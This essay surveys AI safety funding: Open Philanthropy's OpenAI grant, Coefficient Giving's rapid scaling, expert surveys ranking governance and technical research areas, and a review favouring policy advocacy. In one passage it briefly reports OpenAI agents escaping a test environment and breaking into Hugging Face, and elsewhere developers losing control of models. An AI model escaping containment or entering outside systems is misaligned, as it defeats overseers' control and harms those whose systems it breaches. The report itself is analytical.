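A grant can clear the bar without being likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy describes high-risk philanthropy as a "hits business", where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. Muehlhauser's model for such a success was the Nunn–Lugar Act. In 1991 two American foundations paid for a task force on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. Its report impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law the same year to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser accepted that the AI programme might never fund anything as successful.

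Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $1 million, and each has a 5% chance of producing 1,000 units of benefit. The expected benefit is 50 units per grant, more than either grant in the table offers, but there is a 36% chance that all 20 fail. Open Philanthropy's *Worldview Diversification* argues that a foundation can accept such odds because, unlike an investor, it does not go bankrupt when its projects achieve nothing. The argument covers only failures that leave the world as it was, so it is weaker for AI grants that might do harm.

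### The OpenAI grant

The best-known of these bets was a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, according to its *OpenAI General Support* (2017). Holden Karnofsky, then the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. The funder thought that if transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on safety. It also expected close involvement to help it react to events it could not predict.

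The funder disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be benefiting from the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about safety. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined.

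A more serious charge is that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated AI. The main defence is that OpenAI would certainly have started without the grant, and would either have raised money from investors somewhat earlier than 2019 or have received more from its original donors. This argument appears in an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, and Campos and Schiff attribute it to Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant.

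A critic in the discussion compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough impressive enough to attract large investors. The effect of the $30 million grant then depends on how much other money OpenAI had. With $100 million from other donors, the grant raises the chance of a breakthrough from 63% to 73%. With $1 billion, the chance is already above 99.99%, and the grant adds about a thousandth of a percentage point. OpenAI's founding donors had promised up to $1 billion, so the dispute is partly about whether OpenAI could really have used that money. The defender also rejected the urn comparison, because investors often back a research company because of its story and smaller achievements.

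If $30 million made little difference to OpenAI, as the defence claims, the case for the grant rests on what Karnofsky achieved on the board. The defender said that Karnofsky encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to show what difference any board member makes. The defender also remembered Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, offering the seat as a friendly invitation rather than as a way to secure money that OpenAI needed. It is therefore unclear how much the grant helped or harmed, and whether it did good on balance.

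### Spending over $1 billion a year

By 2026 the funder had changed its pace. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

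In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. In the spring, while recruiting grantmakers, it had expected to give about $1 billion to AI safety and biosecurity together (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), or to find out why the problem is so hard. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmation.

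Some decisions take even less time. Twelve days after first talking to the funder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. One team at Coefficient Giving plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other teams hedge across earlier and later dates.

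Coefficient Giving has begun to look for people to start new organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and invites founders to build similar institutions for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* describes the offer as up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams.

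Coefficient Giving says it now has more promising opportunities than its staff can assess, whereas in 2021 the complaint was a lack of good grants. Each of its grantmakers is responsible for at least $10 million a year on average, and Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people do this work worldwide. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, had already admitted that a lack of grantmakers had held the programme back, though he was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

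Removing sign-offs saves time on grants that would have passed anyway, but it removes a chance to catch a harmful one. That risk may be smaller than it would have been in Muehlhauser's programme, because the $1 billion goes to technical work, security and field-building. At Open Philanthropy, uncertainty about whether an intervention would help or harm had come up more often in AI governance than in technical alignment research. Support for technical work can still be controversial for years, as the OpenAI grant was.

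### Why the hurry

Coefficient Giving is moving faster partly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did before, possibly within a few years. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking also expects it sooner, citing rapid progress in AI capabilities, systems that write code on their own, and AI companies' revenue growth.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges that these forecasts are uncertain. Muehlhauser's range for the start of crunch time spanned 35 years, and he thought it unclear whether anyone could make successful long-range forecasts.

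A real chance that transformative AI arrives within a few years is enough to justify a team that prepares for it, but it is a weaker reason to spend most of the money this decade. If transformative AI is decades away, later grantmakers will probably understand the problem much better, and the earlier plan to spread spending over 20 to 50 years looks sensible. Coefficient Giving thinks most of its current work would be worth doing even in that case.

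The other reason for haste is an expected surge in donations. In TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, predicts that people and foundations made rich by AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The estimate comes from an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who valued the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion and assumed they would give away 10% a year. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation.

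The expected wave of funding makes a dollar more valuable now for two reasons. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so those that grow now will be able to use the later money well. And if returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours assumes, the marginal dollar does a quarter as much good in a field that receives $4 billion a year as in one that receives $1 billion. An expected increase in funding therefore lowers the bar set by the last dollar, just as the losses of 2022 raised it. Coefficient Giving has applied similar reasoning to global health, where it raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion and called the increase a one-off.

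How much money will arrive is very uncertain. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic has now gone public, which removes one obstacle. But Chen also asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on a draft put the chance at 10% or more. A fall of that size would reduce Ransohoff's figure of $37 billion a year to about $7 billion. That is still much more than Coefficient Giving spends on AI safety, but nobody knows what share would go to AI safety.

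The two reasons for spending quickly also depend on each other. Both are stronger if AI progress continues, because transformative AI is then closer and the donors are richer. If progress stalls and share prices collapse, transformative AI is further away and the new donors have less to give. Coefficient Giving would then have helped its grantees expand to a size that it might have to support alone. One commenter on Chen's questions thought that this might not matter much, because funding would be worth far less in such a world. This is true of the urgent work, but less true of a research organisation with hundreds of millions of dollars in commitments.

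### Small grants for new organisations

The wave has led another funder in the movement to concentrate on much smaller grants. In 2026 EA Funds replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $43,000. Most of the new fund's grants will be below $150,000, and EA Funds expects to make none above about $1 million from it for now. The new fund started with roughly $1 million, and the grant to Resolution alone is about 160 times that amount.

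EA Funds argues, "What's scarce is organizations." Courses and fellowships already train plenty of people, but few programmes help start new organisations to employ them. The number of founders is not fixed, because starting an organisation often means choosing months of uncertain fundraising over a safe job. Whether a pilot project happens can depend on a first grant of $25,000. The fund therefore takes applications from anyone at any time, including for ideas that no funder has thought of, and expects most grants to achieve little or nothing.

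Large funders have a practical reason to leave small grants to others. A grantmaker responsible for $10 million a year would have to make 67 grants of $150,000, but only one or two of the size that Project Tailwind offers. Small grants take a lot of grantmakers' time per dollar, which matters if that time is the main constraint. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because there are too few people to assess proposals. But a funder that makes only large grants relies on someone else to have made the small ones first.

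It is hard to judge whether organisations are scarcer than grantmakers or researchers, because EA Funds and Coefficient Giving each have an interest in the shortage they describe. EA Funds is raising money to start organisations, and Coefficient Giving was recruiting when it described a shortage of staff. They agree, however, that money is no longer the main limit.

### One funder's influence over a field

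By 2023, Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to reduce extreme AI risk. Campos and Schiff think the effect of this money on the field is hard to overstate, because it supported everything from student training to new research organisations and let the funder express its strategic preferences through all of them. They also worry that funders with close social ties to AI companies could be reluctant to support work that those companies would see as hostile.

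In late 2024, critics argued in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a thread named after Muehlhauser's username, that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, would not support right-of-centre AI policy groups. One critic thought Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so its preferences would discourage people from working with the political right at all. He added that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could reduce a group's chances of a grant.

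Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. But he disputed the 95% figure and said his team regularly recommended such groups to other donors. Millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for them, but after years of searching, his team had found only a few that seemed good enough. He also posted examples of the funder's staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies, although two of the people he listed turned out to have no connection to the funder.

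His critic replied that Muehlhauser's team did not know most of the people who could do this work, partly because of the funder's own earlier choices. This is hard to settle from the number of good applications, because the funder would see a shortage of groups whether suitable people did not exist or expected rejection and never started one. In *The Flood*, Leicht made a related criticism in July 2026, arguing that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, that most of them think about tactics in much the same way, and that giving them a lot of new money could provoke a backlash.

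Tuna responded to the general concern in an interview with Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, saying that she and Moskovitz had always intended the organisation's research to help any donor, not just themselves. More donors would reduce the dependence on one fortune, but they would not necessarily bring different ideas, because many of Anthropic's staff belong to the same movement. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer and 80,000 Hours, so even public discussion of these problems partly depends on it.

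Another worry is whether safety research is independent of AI companies. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving had granted it $36 million in 2025 and has since recommended more than $70 million. Berger told the news site Semafor that philanthropy is a natural funder of such work, because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that he and Tuna moved the stake, worth about $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in 2025, partly to dispel the impression of a conflict of interest.

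TNW points out, however, that the next wave of money will come from shares in the companies that grantees like Redwood examine. If those shares fell, the budget for independent scrutiny would shrink just when investors had new reasons to doubt the companies. The older donors may not be able to make up the difference. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major funder of AI safety, are also heavily exposed to AI.

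## Expert surveys: ranking governance goals and research areas

Open Philanthropy's grantmakers and their advisers disagreed about which AI governance goals were worth funding, so Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities to survey a much larger group. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ran a similar survey on technical research.

### Fifty-three governance goals

In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent a questionnaire to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 answered. Among other things, it asked how they would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* illustrates the term with two examples from global health and development, better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy rates in sub-Saharan Africa. Hear This Idea's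 *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 podcast interview with one of the people who ran the survey, gives two examples for AI, better monitoring of large computing clusters around the world and more government spending on security features in AI chips. Goals like these don't specify a method, so a funder who wanted more secure chips could pay for engineering research, a policy paper or a lobbying campaign.

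Respondents also described their "theory of victory", their main plan for how humanity could manage the development and use of transformative AI and get lasting good results. For example, in the plan Aird outlined in the interview, developers first have to make AI systems try to do what their operators want. Everyone able to build or use the most advanced systems must then act responsibly, have enough time to work carefully, and know that they have that time. Aird thought that one to three leading developers could plausibly make a pact and check that everyone kept to it, but that 20 would find this very hard.

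How good a goal looks depends on the theory behind it. Keeping the number of leading developers small is central to Aird's outline, but it could look dangerous to someone who mainly fears that one company or government will seize power. Answers to both questions can help a funder tell whether people who dislike a goal expect it to fail or have a different plan in mind.

Rethink Priorities sets conditions on how readers may share the full results. At first it approved each reader individually, but it later opened the folder to anyone with the link, under the same conditions. As a result, there has been little open debate about which of the 53 goals ranked highest, and outsiders cannot easily judge how much the results influenced later grants.

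Aird said in the interview that the field had no single plan that people were confident would work, but had a range of decent candidates, some more developed than others. He also mentioned a survey of people working on AI risk, probably this one, in which respondents gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2042. Machine learning researchers in general had said about 2060.

A response rate of 47% is high for a survey of this kind. Aird guessed that his team of about eight people made up 10% of the field, so the 107 replies may well have come from most of the people then working on the subject, along with others in related jobs. A bigger problem than coverage is that people in such a small field read each other's work and often rely on the same funders, so their answers are not 107 independent judgements. Some respondents were probably assessing goals that Open Philanthropy already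 paid them to pursue.

The funding question did have one advantage, in that respondents could object to a goal they thought harmful. On Hear This Idea, Aird lists seven ways AI governance work can backfire. For example, a machine learning course meant to train safety researchers might mostly speed up AI. A campaign might tie the issue to one political party, or a hasty policy might stay in place when waiting a year could have produced a better one.

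### One hundred and five research areas

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which technical research on AI reliability and security would reduce risk the most per extra dollar. They listed 105 research areas in 20 categories, based on recent literature and conversations with about 15 experts, and deliberately left out governance. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written papers that the team considered good examples of work in each area. Fifty-three (about 10%) responded. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated areas within them, so each area received about five assessments on average.

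The ratings measured agreement with two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million in additional, targeted funding over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress on the area's problems.

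O'Brien and colleagues averaged each area's ratings on the two measures and multiplied the averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They multiplied because they thought an area should do well on both measures to be a priority. The top five were as follows, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
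| Testing models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities. Research on how several AI systems interact also did well, with every area in that category in the top 30. Theoretical work on why deep learning succeeds came near the bottom, and the study of how training algorithms search for good solutions scored lowest, at 4.67. All but one respondent rated at least one area 4 or higher on both measures.

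O'Brien and colleagues also list areas that experts considered important but did not expect $10 million to advance very far. These had the largest gaps:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) |
| Understanding how language models reason internally, and the limits of that reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
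| Preventing models from copying themselves out or leaking their own data | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) |
| Confidential computing, which keeps data and models protected while in use | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) |

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who steals them has the model. Most of these areas are security engineering, which may need larger projects over several years. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments should fund some of them. The same reasoning applies to a very large private funder such as Coefficient Giving, which may learn more from this list than from the top five because it can afford projects that need far more than $10 million.

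### Problems with the ranking

The top score is very sensitive to individual answers. Only three people rated the importance of forecasting new abilities, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third place, and if one had given it a 3, to sixth. Results with more raters are steadier, so the scores for the fourth and sixth areas are better guides than the exact order of the top three. Nine people rated monitoring AI agents, which came fourth, and they largely agreed. Sixteen rated research on detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, which came sixth, and their ratings varied less than those for most other areas.

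Another 29 areas had too few ratings to be ranked, so their absence from the ranking does not reflect their merits. These areas include everything under privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research.

A promise score also does not measure how much good the money would do. Suppose solving area X would remove 2% of the risk from AI and solving area Y would remove 40%. An expert might agree that X would reduce risk significantly and strongly agree that Y would, which gives X a 4 and Y a 5 for importance. Suppose also that $10 million would get researchers 5% of the way to solving X, which scores 4 for tractability, but only 1% of the way to solving Y, which scores 2. X then has a promise score of 16 (4 × 4) and Y has 10 (5 × 2), but spending the money on Y would remove 0.4% of the risk, four times the 0.1% removed by spending it on X.

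This can happen because a five-point scale limits how much scores can differ. The highest promise score in the survey is less than five times the lowest, a far narrower range than the 80,000 Hours scores allow. The product also depends on how the answers are numbered. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, the top five would stay in the same order, but access control would fall from 44th to 48th.

O'Brien and colleagues did not ask about neglectedness, the third factor in the standard method for comparing problems. The tractability question was about additional money, so respondents could have given lower ratings to areas they knew were already well funded. But they were not told how much each area received, and it is unclear how many took this into account. The conclusion that testing for dangerous capabilities is underfunded therefore has limited support. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured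 such work wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for talented people, but the survey did not compare spending across areas.

Experts also rated their own fields, and may have exaggerated the value of their work. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the bias should be more even across areas because they asked every expert to rate their own field. This is partly convincing, since the order is unaffected if all specialists exaggerate by the same amount, and not all of them rated their own subject highly. For example, the ten people who rated the use of AI feedback to train other AI systems gave it averages of only 3.10 for importance and 2.80 for tractability. But specialists in some fields may be more optimistic than those in others, and O'Brien and colleagues could not check this because the responses were anonymous. They suggest that future surveys record each respondent's specialism.

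Different people also often rated different areas, so the ranking compares a weapons specialist's idea of a "significant" reduction in risk with a cryptographer's. Few respondents had to say which of two very different areas deserved funding, which is the choice a funder faces.

The definition of severe harm poses a further problem for longtermists, since it includes both a software failure that costs $10 billion and human extinction. An expert could give an area the top rating for importance because it would prevent many such failures, even if it did almost nothing to prevent extinction. The ranking may therefore suit a government better than a funder focused on existential risk.

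The importance question also gave respondents no way to record possible harm. One respondent worried that the top-ranked area, research on forecasting new abilities, might help developers make AI more capable and so cancel out its safety benefits. Muehlhauser was similarly troubled by uncertainty over whether AI governance work would do good or harm, but in this survey the concern appears only in a written comment and does not affect the score.

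Averages also hide disagreement. Experts disagreed most about the tractability of AI architectures whose safety can be formally verified, which 12 of them rated at an average of 3.33. The variance was close to 3, which on a five-point scale means that many people chose answers near the two ends. An area that everybody thinks is fairly good gets a higher promise score than one that half the experts consider excellent and half consider hopeless, but a funder looking for a few enormous successes might prefer the second.

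O'Brien and colleagues missed their target for the number of respondents and ask readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many. They accept that a limit of $10 million over two years counts against long-term research, but chose it to help people who have to allocate funds soon. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions missing from the list. Asking many specialists helped here, since a grantmaker working alone would probably have missed some of them.

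### Interpretability as a partial check

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. Of the 76 research areas in the survey, respondents ranked testing and applying interpretability methods 13th, with little disagreement. They ranked feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the concepts and mechanisms inside a network piece by piece, 60th, with much disagreement.

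Several leading teams have since moved in the direction this ordering suggests. *Interpretability team priorities update*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, announced that the company's team would focus less on fully explaining neural networks and more on safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was going better and was already the basis of monitoring tools. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, had earlier used *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to describe a shift towards tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

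This mildly supports the survey, but it was not much of a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, the early optimism had already faded by 2024 and 2025. Methods that worked on simplified models had failed on real ones, and attempts to use them for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, had generally done no better than simpler techniques. Respondents probably knew about some of these disappointments when they answered. The survey's two-year limit also favours research with quick results, as does Anthropic's 18-month goal. Both would undervalue a full explanation of neural networks that took ten years, even if it were extremely valuable.

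All three survey respondents who rated the importance of understanding how language models reason gave it a 5, but they and a fourth respondent were less sure that $10 million would achieve much. Experts seem to have been more doubtful about how soon this understanding would arrive than about its value.

### Asking about cost or severity

Two expert surveys published in 2026 covered different questions and produced different priorities. Neither comes from a utilitarian think tank, but a funder might use their rankings in the same way as a think tank's.

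*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse. Most of the lead authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, or for RAND, an American research institute. The team interviewed experts, held a workshop where 14 participants scored the options, and asked seven more people how hard each option would be to carry out. They produced one list ranked by importance and another ranked by cost-effectiveness. The second list accounts for the effort needed and for how much others are already doing, a form of neglectedness that O'Brien and colleagues did not include. "Cost" covers practical difficulty and the need for coordination as well as money.

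The top-ranked item for importance was a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, and for cost-effectiveness it was a shared online collection of security tools and guidance. Only two items appear in both top tens: systems for sharing information about threats and incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance but was not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness. This fits the earlier survey, in which experts rated it important but difficult.

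Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the lists differ because the cheapest gains come from basic resources the field still lacks, while many of the most important projects need governments or large institutions. A funder should not simply work down the cost-effectiveness list. A common glossary of AI security terms, which ranked ninth, may be an excellent use of the first $100,000, but it could not use $10 million. Once the cheap resources exist, the harder projects may be the best remaining choice.

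Irregular, whose staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, also has a conflict of interest, because it sells security testing and standards for such testing came second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, along with the interests of an author whose start-up makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias in the method and recommendations. The 2025 survey had a similar problem, because researchers rated fields that might receive the money, but readers of this study at least know who stands to gain.

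The other exercise dealt with risks instead of solutions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. This lets people correct misunderstandings without deferring to whoever is most senior. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds.

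For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Unlike a simple rating, this format let participants express both a likely outcome and a small chance of disaster. The threshold for catastrophic losses was originally $10 billion, the same as the one for severe harm in the 2025 survey. Saeri and colleagues raised it after a trial run because some AI-related damage already exceeded $10 billion a year.

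The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little. Survey results also depend heavily on which items are listed and who is consulted. For example, the 2025 survey included research on reducing concentration of power, but too few respondents rated that area for it to appear in the results.

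The same experts gave different rankings when the question changed. Asked to name the three risks that most concerned them, they chose weapons and cyberattacks most often. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this measure but 20th for severity. One reason may be that participants rated severity only for risks within their expertise but chose their main concerns from all 24. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to assume that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%. Environmental harm then tied with weapons and dangerous capabilities for the highest estimate, at about 12% each.

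| Exercise | What experts judged | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Importance multiplied by progress from $10 million over two years | Forecasting new abilities |
| Gekker and colleagues, importance | Significance for AI security | National deterrence strategy |
| Gekker and colleagues, cost-effectiveness | Importance relative to effort and existing work | Shared collection of tools and guidance |
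| Saeri and colleagues, severity | Expected harm over five years without new precautions | Dangerous capabilities, in a near-tie |
| Saeri and colleagues, concern | The three most worrying risks | Weapons and cyberattacks |

A severity ranking covers only the scale of a problem. Saeri and colleagues warn against using the fall in risk from taking precautions to judge which problems are easiest to reduce, since risks that start higher also have further to fall. They did not ask which precautions would work or how much they would cost. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless recommends stronger safeguards, enforceable rules and international coordination. These may all be sensible, but the survey does not show which of them a donor should fund first.

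The probabilities also warrant caution. Participants thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

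The choice of experts also affects how risks are ranked. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, 72% of respondents put deliberate misuse by adversaries among the three greatest threats to American national security. Someone who works on national security is likely to notice hostile states first, while a machine learning researcher may first notice gaps in model testing.

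Surveys in this field also go out of date quickly. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that developers lost control of advanced models in several incidents after its survey closed, and that these incidents would surely have affected the answers. O'Brien and colleagues propose a continuously updated survey for this reason. Their tractability ratings probably need updating most, because funding has grown so fast. If the whole field's spending has risen about sixfold since 2024, as Coefficient Giving's has, logarithmic returns would mean that another $10 million now achieves about a sixth as much as it did then.

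## Written reviews: choosing between advocacy, policy and technical research

A written review gives a funder one person's opinion with the reasoning set out, so readers who disagree can see which step they would change. A survey gives many opinions with little reasoning behind each, whereas a review's conclusions depend heavily on one person's assumptions and on where they chose to look.

In 2025 Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, to search AI safety and governance for neglected projects. Dickens published the review that September and stressed that the views were his own. He had three months for the work and no background in policy, and he admits that he spent only an hour on some questions that could have filled a doctoral thesis. He assumed some premises without arguing for them, including that animal welfare matters and that misaligned AI could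 cause human extinction.

### How Dickens narrowed the field

Dickens first chose the areas where he most expected to find good projects and then looked only there, rather than listing and scoring every possible project.

He dropped technical safety research because it already gets much more money than policy work, and because several large funders were looking for neglected research topics. He doubted he could find gaps they had missed. AI companies also pay for safety research, but he thought most of their policy spending went towards opposing safety rules.

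He then put policy advocacy ahead of policy research. Besides working out which rules would help, someone has to write the bills and persuade politicians to pass them. He cites an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, who had run an advocacy group, that governance researchers outnumber advocates by three to one, based on LinkedIn profiles. In its summary of the review, Rethink Priorities suggests that putting safety ideas into practice gets less than 10% as much money as research does, though this too is a quick estimate.

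Timing also favoured advocacy. Dickens puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25% to 75%. Ideally, researchers would spend 10 to 20 years reaching a consensus on how to govern AI before anyone campaigned for it, but by then it would probably be too late.

He used a similar argument to set aside the treatment of digital minds, s-risks (risks of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed) and how good the future will be if people survive. He argued that either transformative AI can help solve these problems, so there is little need to start now, or it can't, perhaps because early decisions become permanent, and there is too little time. He made an exception for animal welfare, where he could see projects that might work quickly. He is unsure about leaving out the rest, which he considers arguably as important as alignment and much more neglected.

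This approach saved time, but it meant he never compared his favourite advocacy projects with the best technical ones. His case for advocacy rests mainly on neglectedness and timing, and much less on evidence that advocacy works.

### Four recommended projects

Dickens ended up with four top projects, in no particular order.

| Project | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to policymakers about extinction risk | Few people do it, and the public already supports regulation | It is hard to predict which lobbying will succeed |
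| Write AI safety legislation | Politicians often sponsor bills that outsiders have drafted | A weak law might reduce the appetite for a stronger one |
| Persuade AI companies to train models to consider animals | At least one leading company already uses an animal welfare benchmark | Current training methods may fail on far more capable systems |
| Find plans for animal welfare after transformative AI | Three to six months of research might be enough | Earlier research found few ideas that would work quickly |

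The argument for drafting bills is that many politicians would support a law on AI risk but few would write one, so an advocate who brings a finished bill has a much easier request to make. Specialist law firms can do most of the drafting. Dickens also cites a 2009 book on lobbying, which found that most factors did not predict success. One of the best predictors was how many former officials a group employed as lobbyists, so he suggests hiring some.

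Several ideas just missed the list. Dickens thinks an international treaty would be the best kind of regulation, but he doesn't know how to get one. He also likes peaceful protests, although talking to policymakers came out ahead in a rough calculation. Money from large funders might make protests look artificial, so he thinks protests are a better choice for small donors. His numbers are mostly rough illustrations. For example, he supposes that an online forum makes each of ten kinds of safety work 20% better, and that each kind is worth one point. The forum is then worth two points, compared with five for well-directed policy work.

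### Alignment in general or alignment for animals

The review's argument about animals was very short. If there is an 80% chance that an AI aligned with human wishes would also be good for animals, there is a 20% chance of a bad outcome. Work on this problem gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety does, so if returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar may do more good on this problem than on AI safety.

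In 2026 Dickens turned this into a cost-effectiveness model. It compares a dollar spent on alignment in general (getting a highly capable AI to pursue any goal without killing everyone) with a dollar spent on making an aligned AI good for animals. The second dollar matters only if someone solves alignment and the resulting AI would otherwise have been bad for animals. These are the main inputs, most of which he chose by intuition:

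| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that someone solves alignment | 12% |
| Chance that an aligned AI is good for animals by default | 70% |
| How many times cheaper the animal problem is to solve | 3 to 30 |
| Multiplier for attracting more people and money to the animal problem | 1 to 10 |
| Badness of the bad outcome for animals, if the good outcome is worth 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

Dickens's model estimates that a dollar makes 1.7 times as much progress on the animal problem as on alignment, after allowing for the chance that the work turns out to be useless. His 90% range runs from 0.22 to 5.1. Multiplying four of the model's inputs gives about the same result. If the two widest ranges are lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), they average about 12 and 4. Multiplying these by the 12% chance that someone solves alignment and the 30% chance that an aligned AI is bad for animals gives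 12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.3, or about 1.7.

Counting only the benefits to animals raises the ratio to 2.7, but this understates the value of general alignment work because it leaves out the benefits to people. The result is also easy to reverse, because if early work on the animal problem attracts no extra people or money, the multiplier is 1 and general alignment work becomes 1.5 times better for animals.

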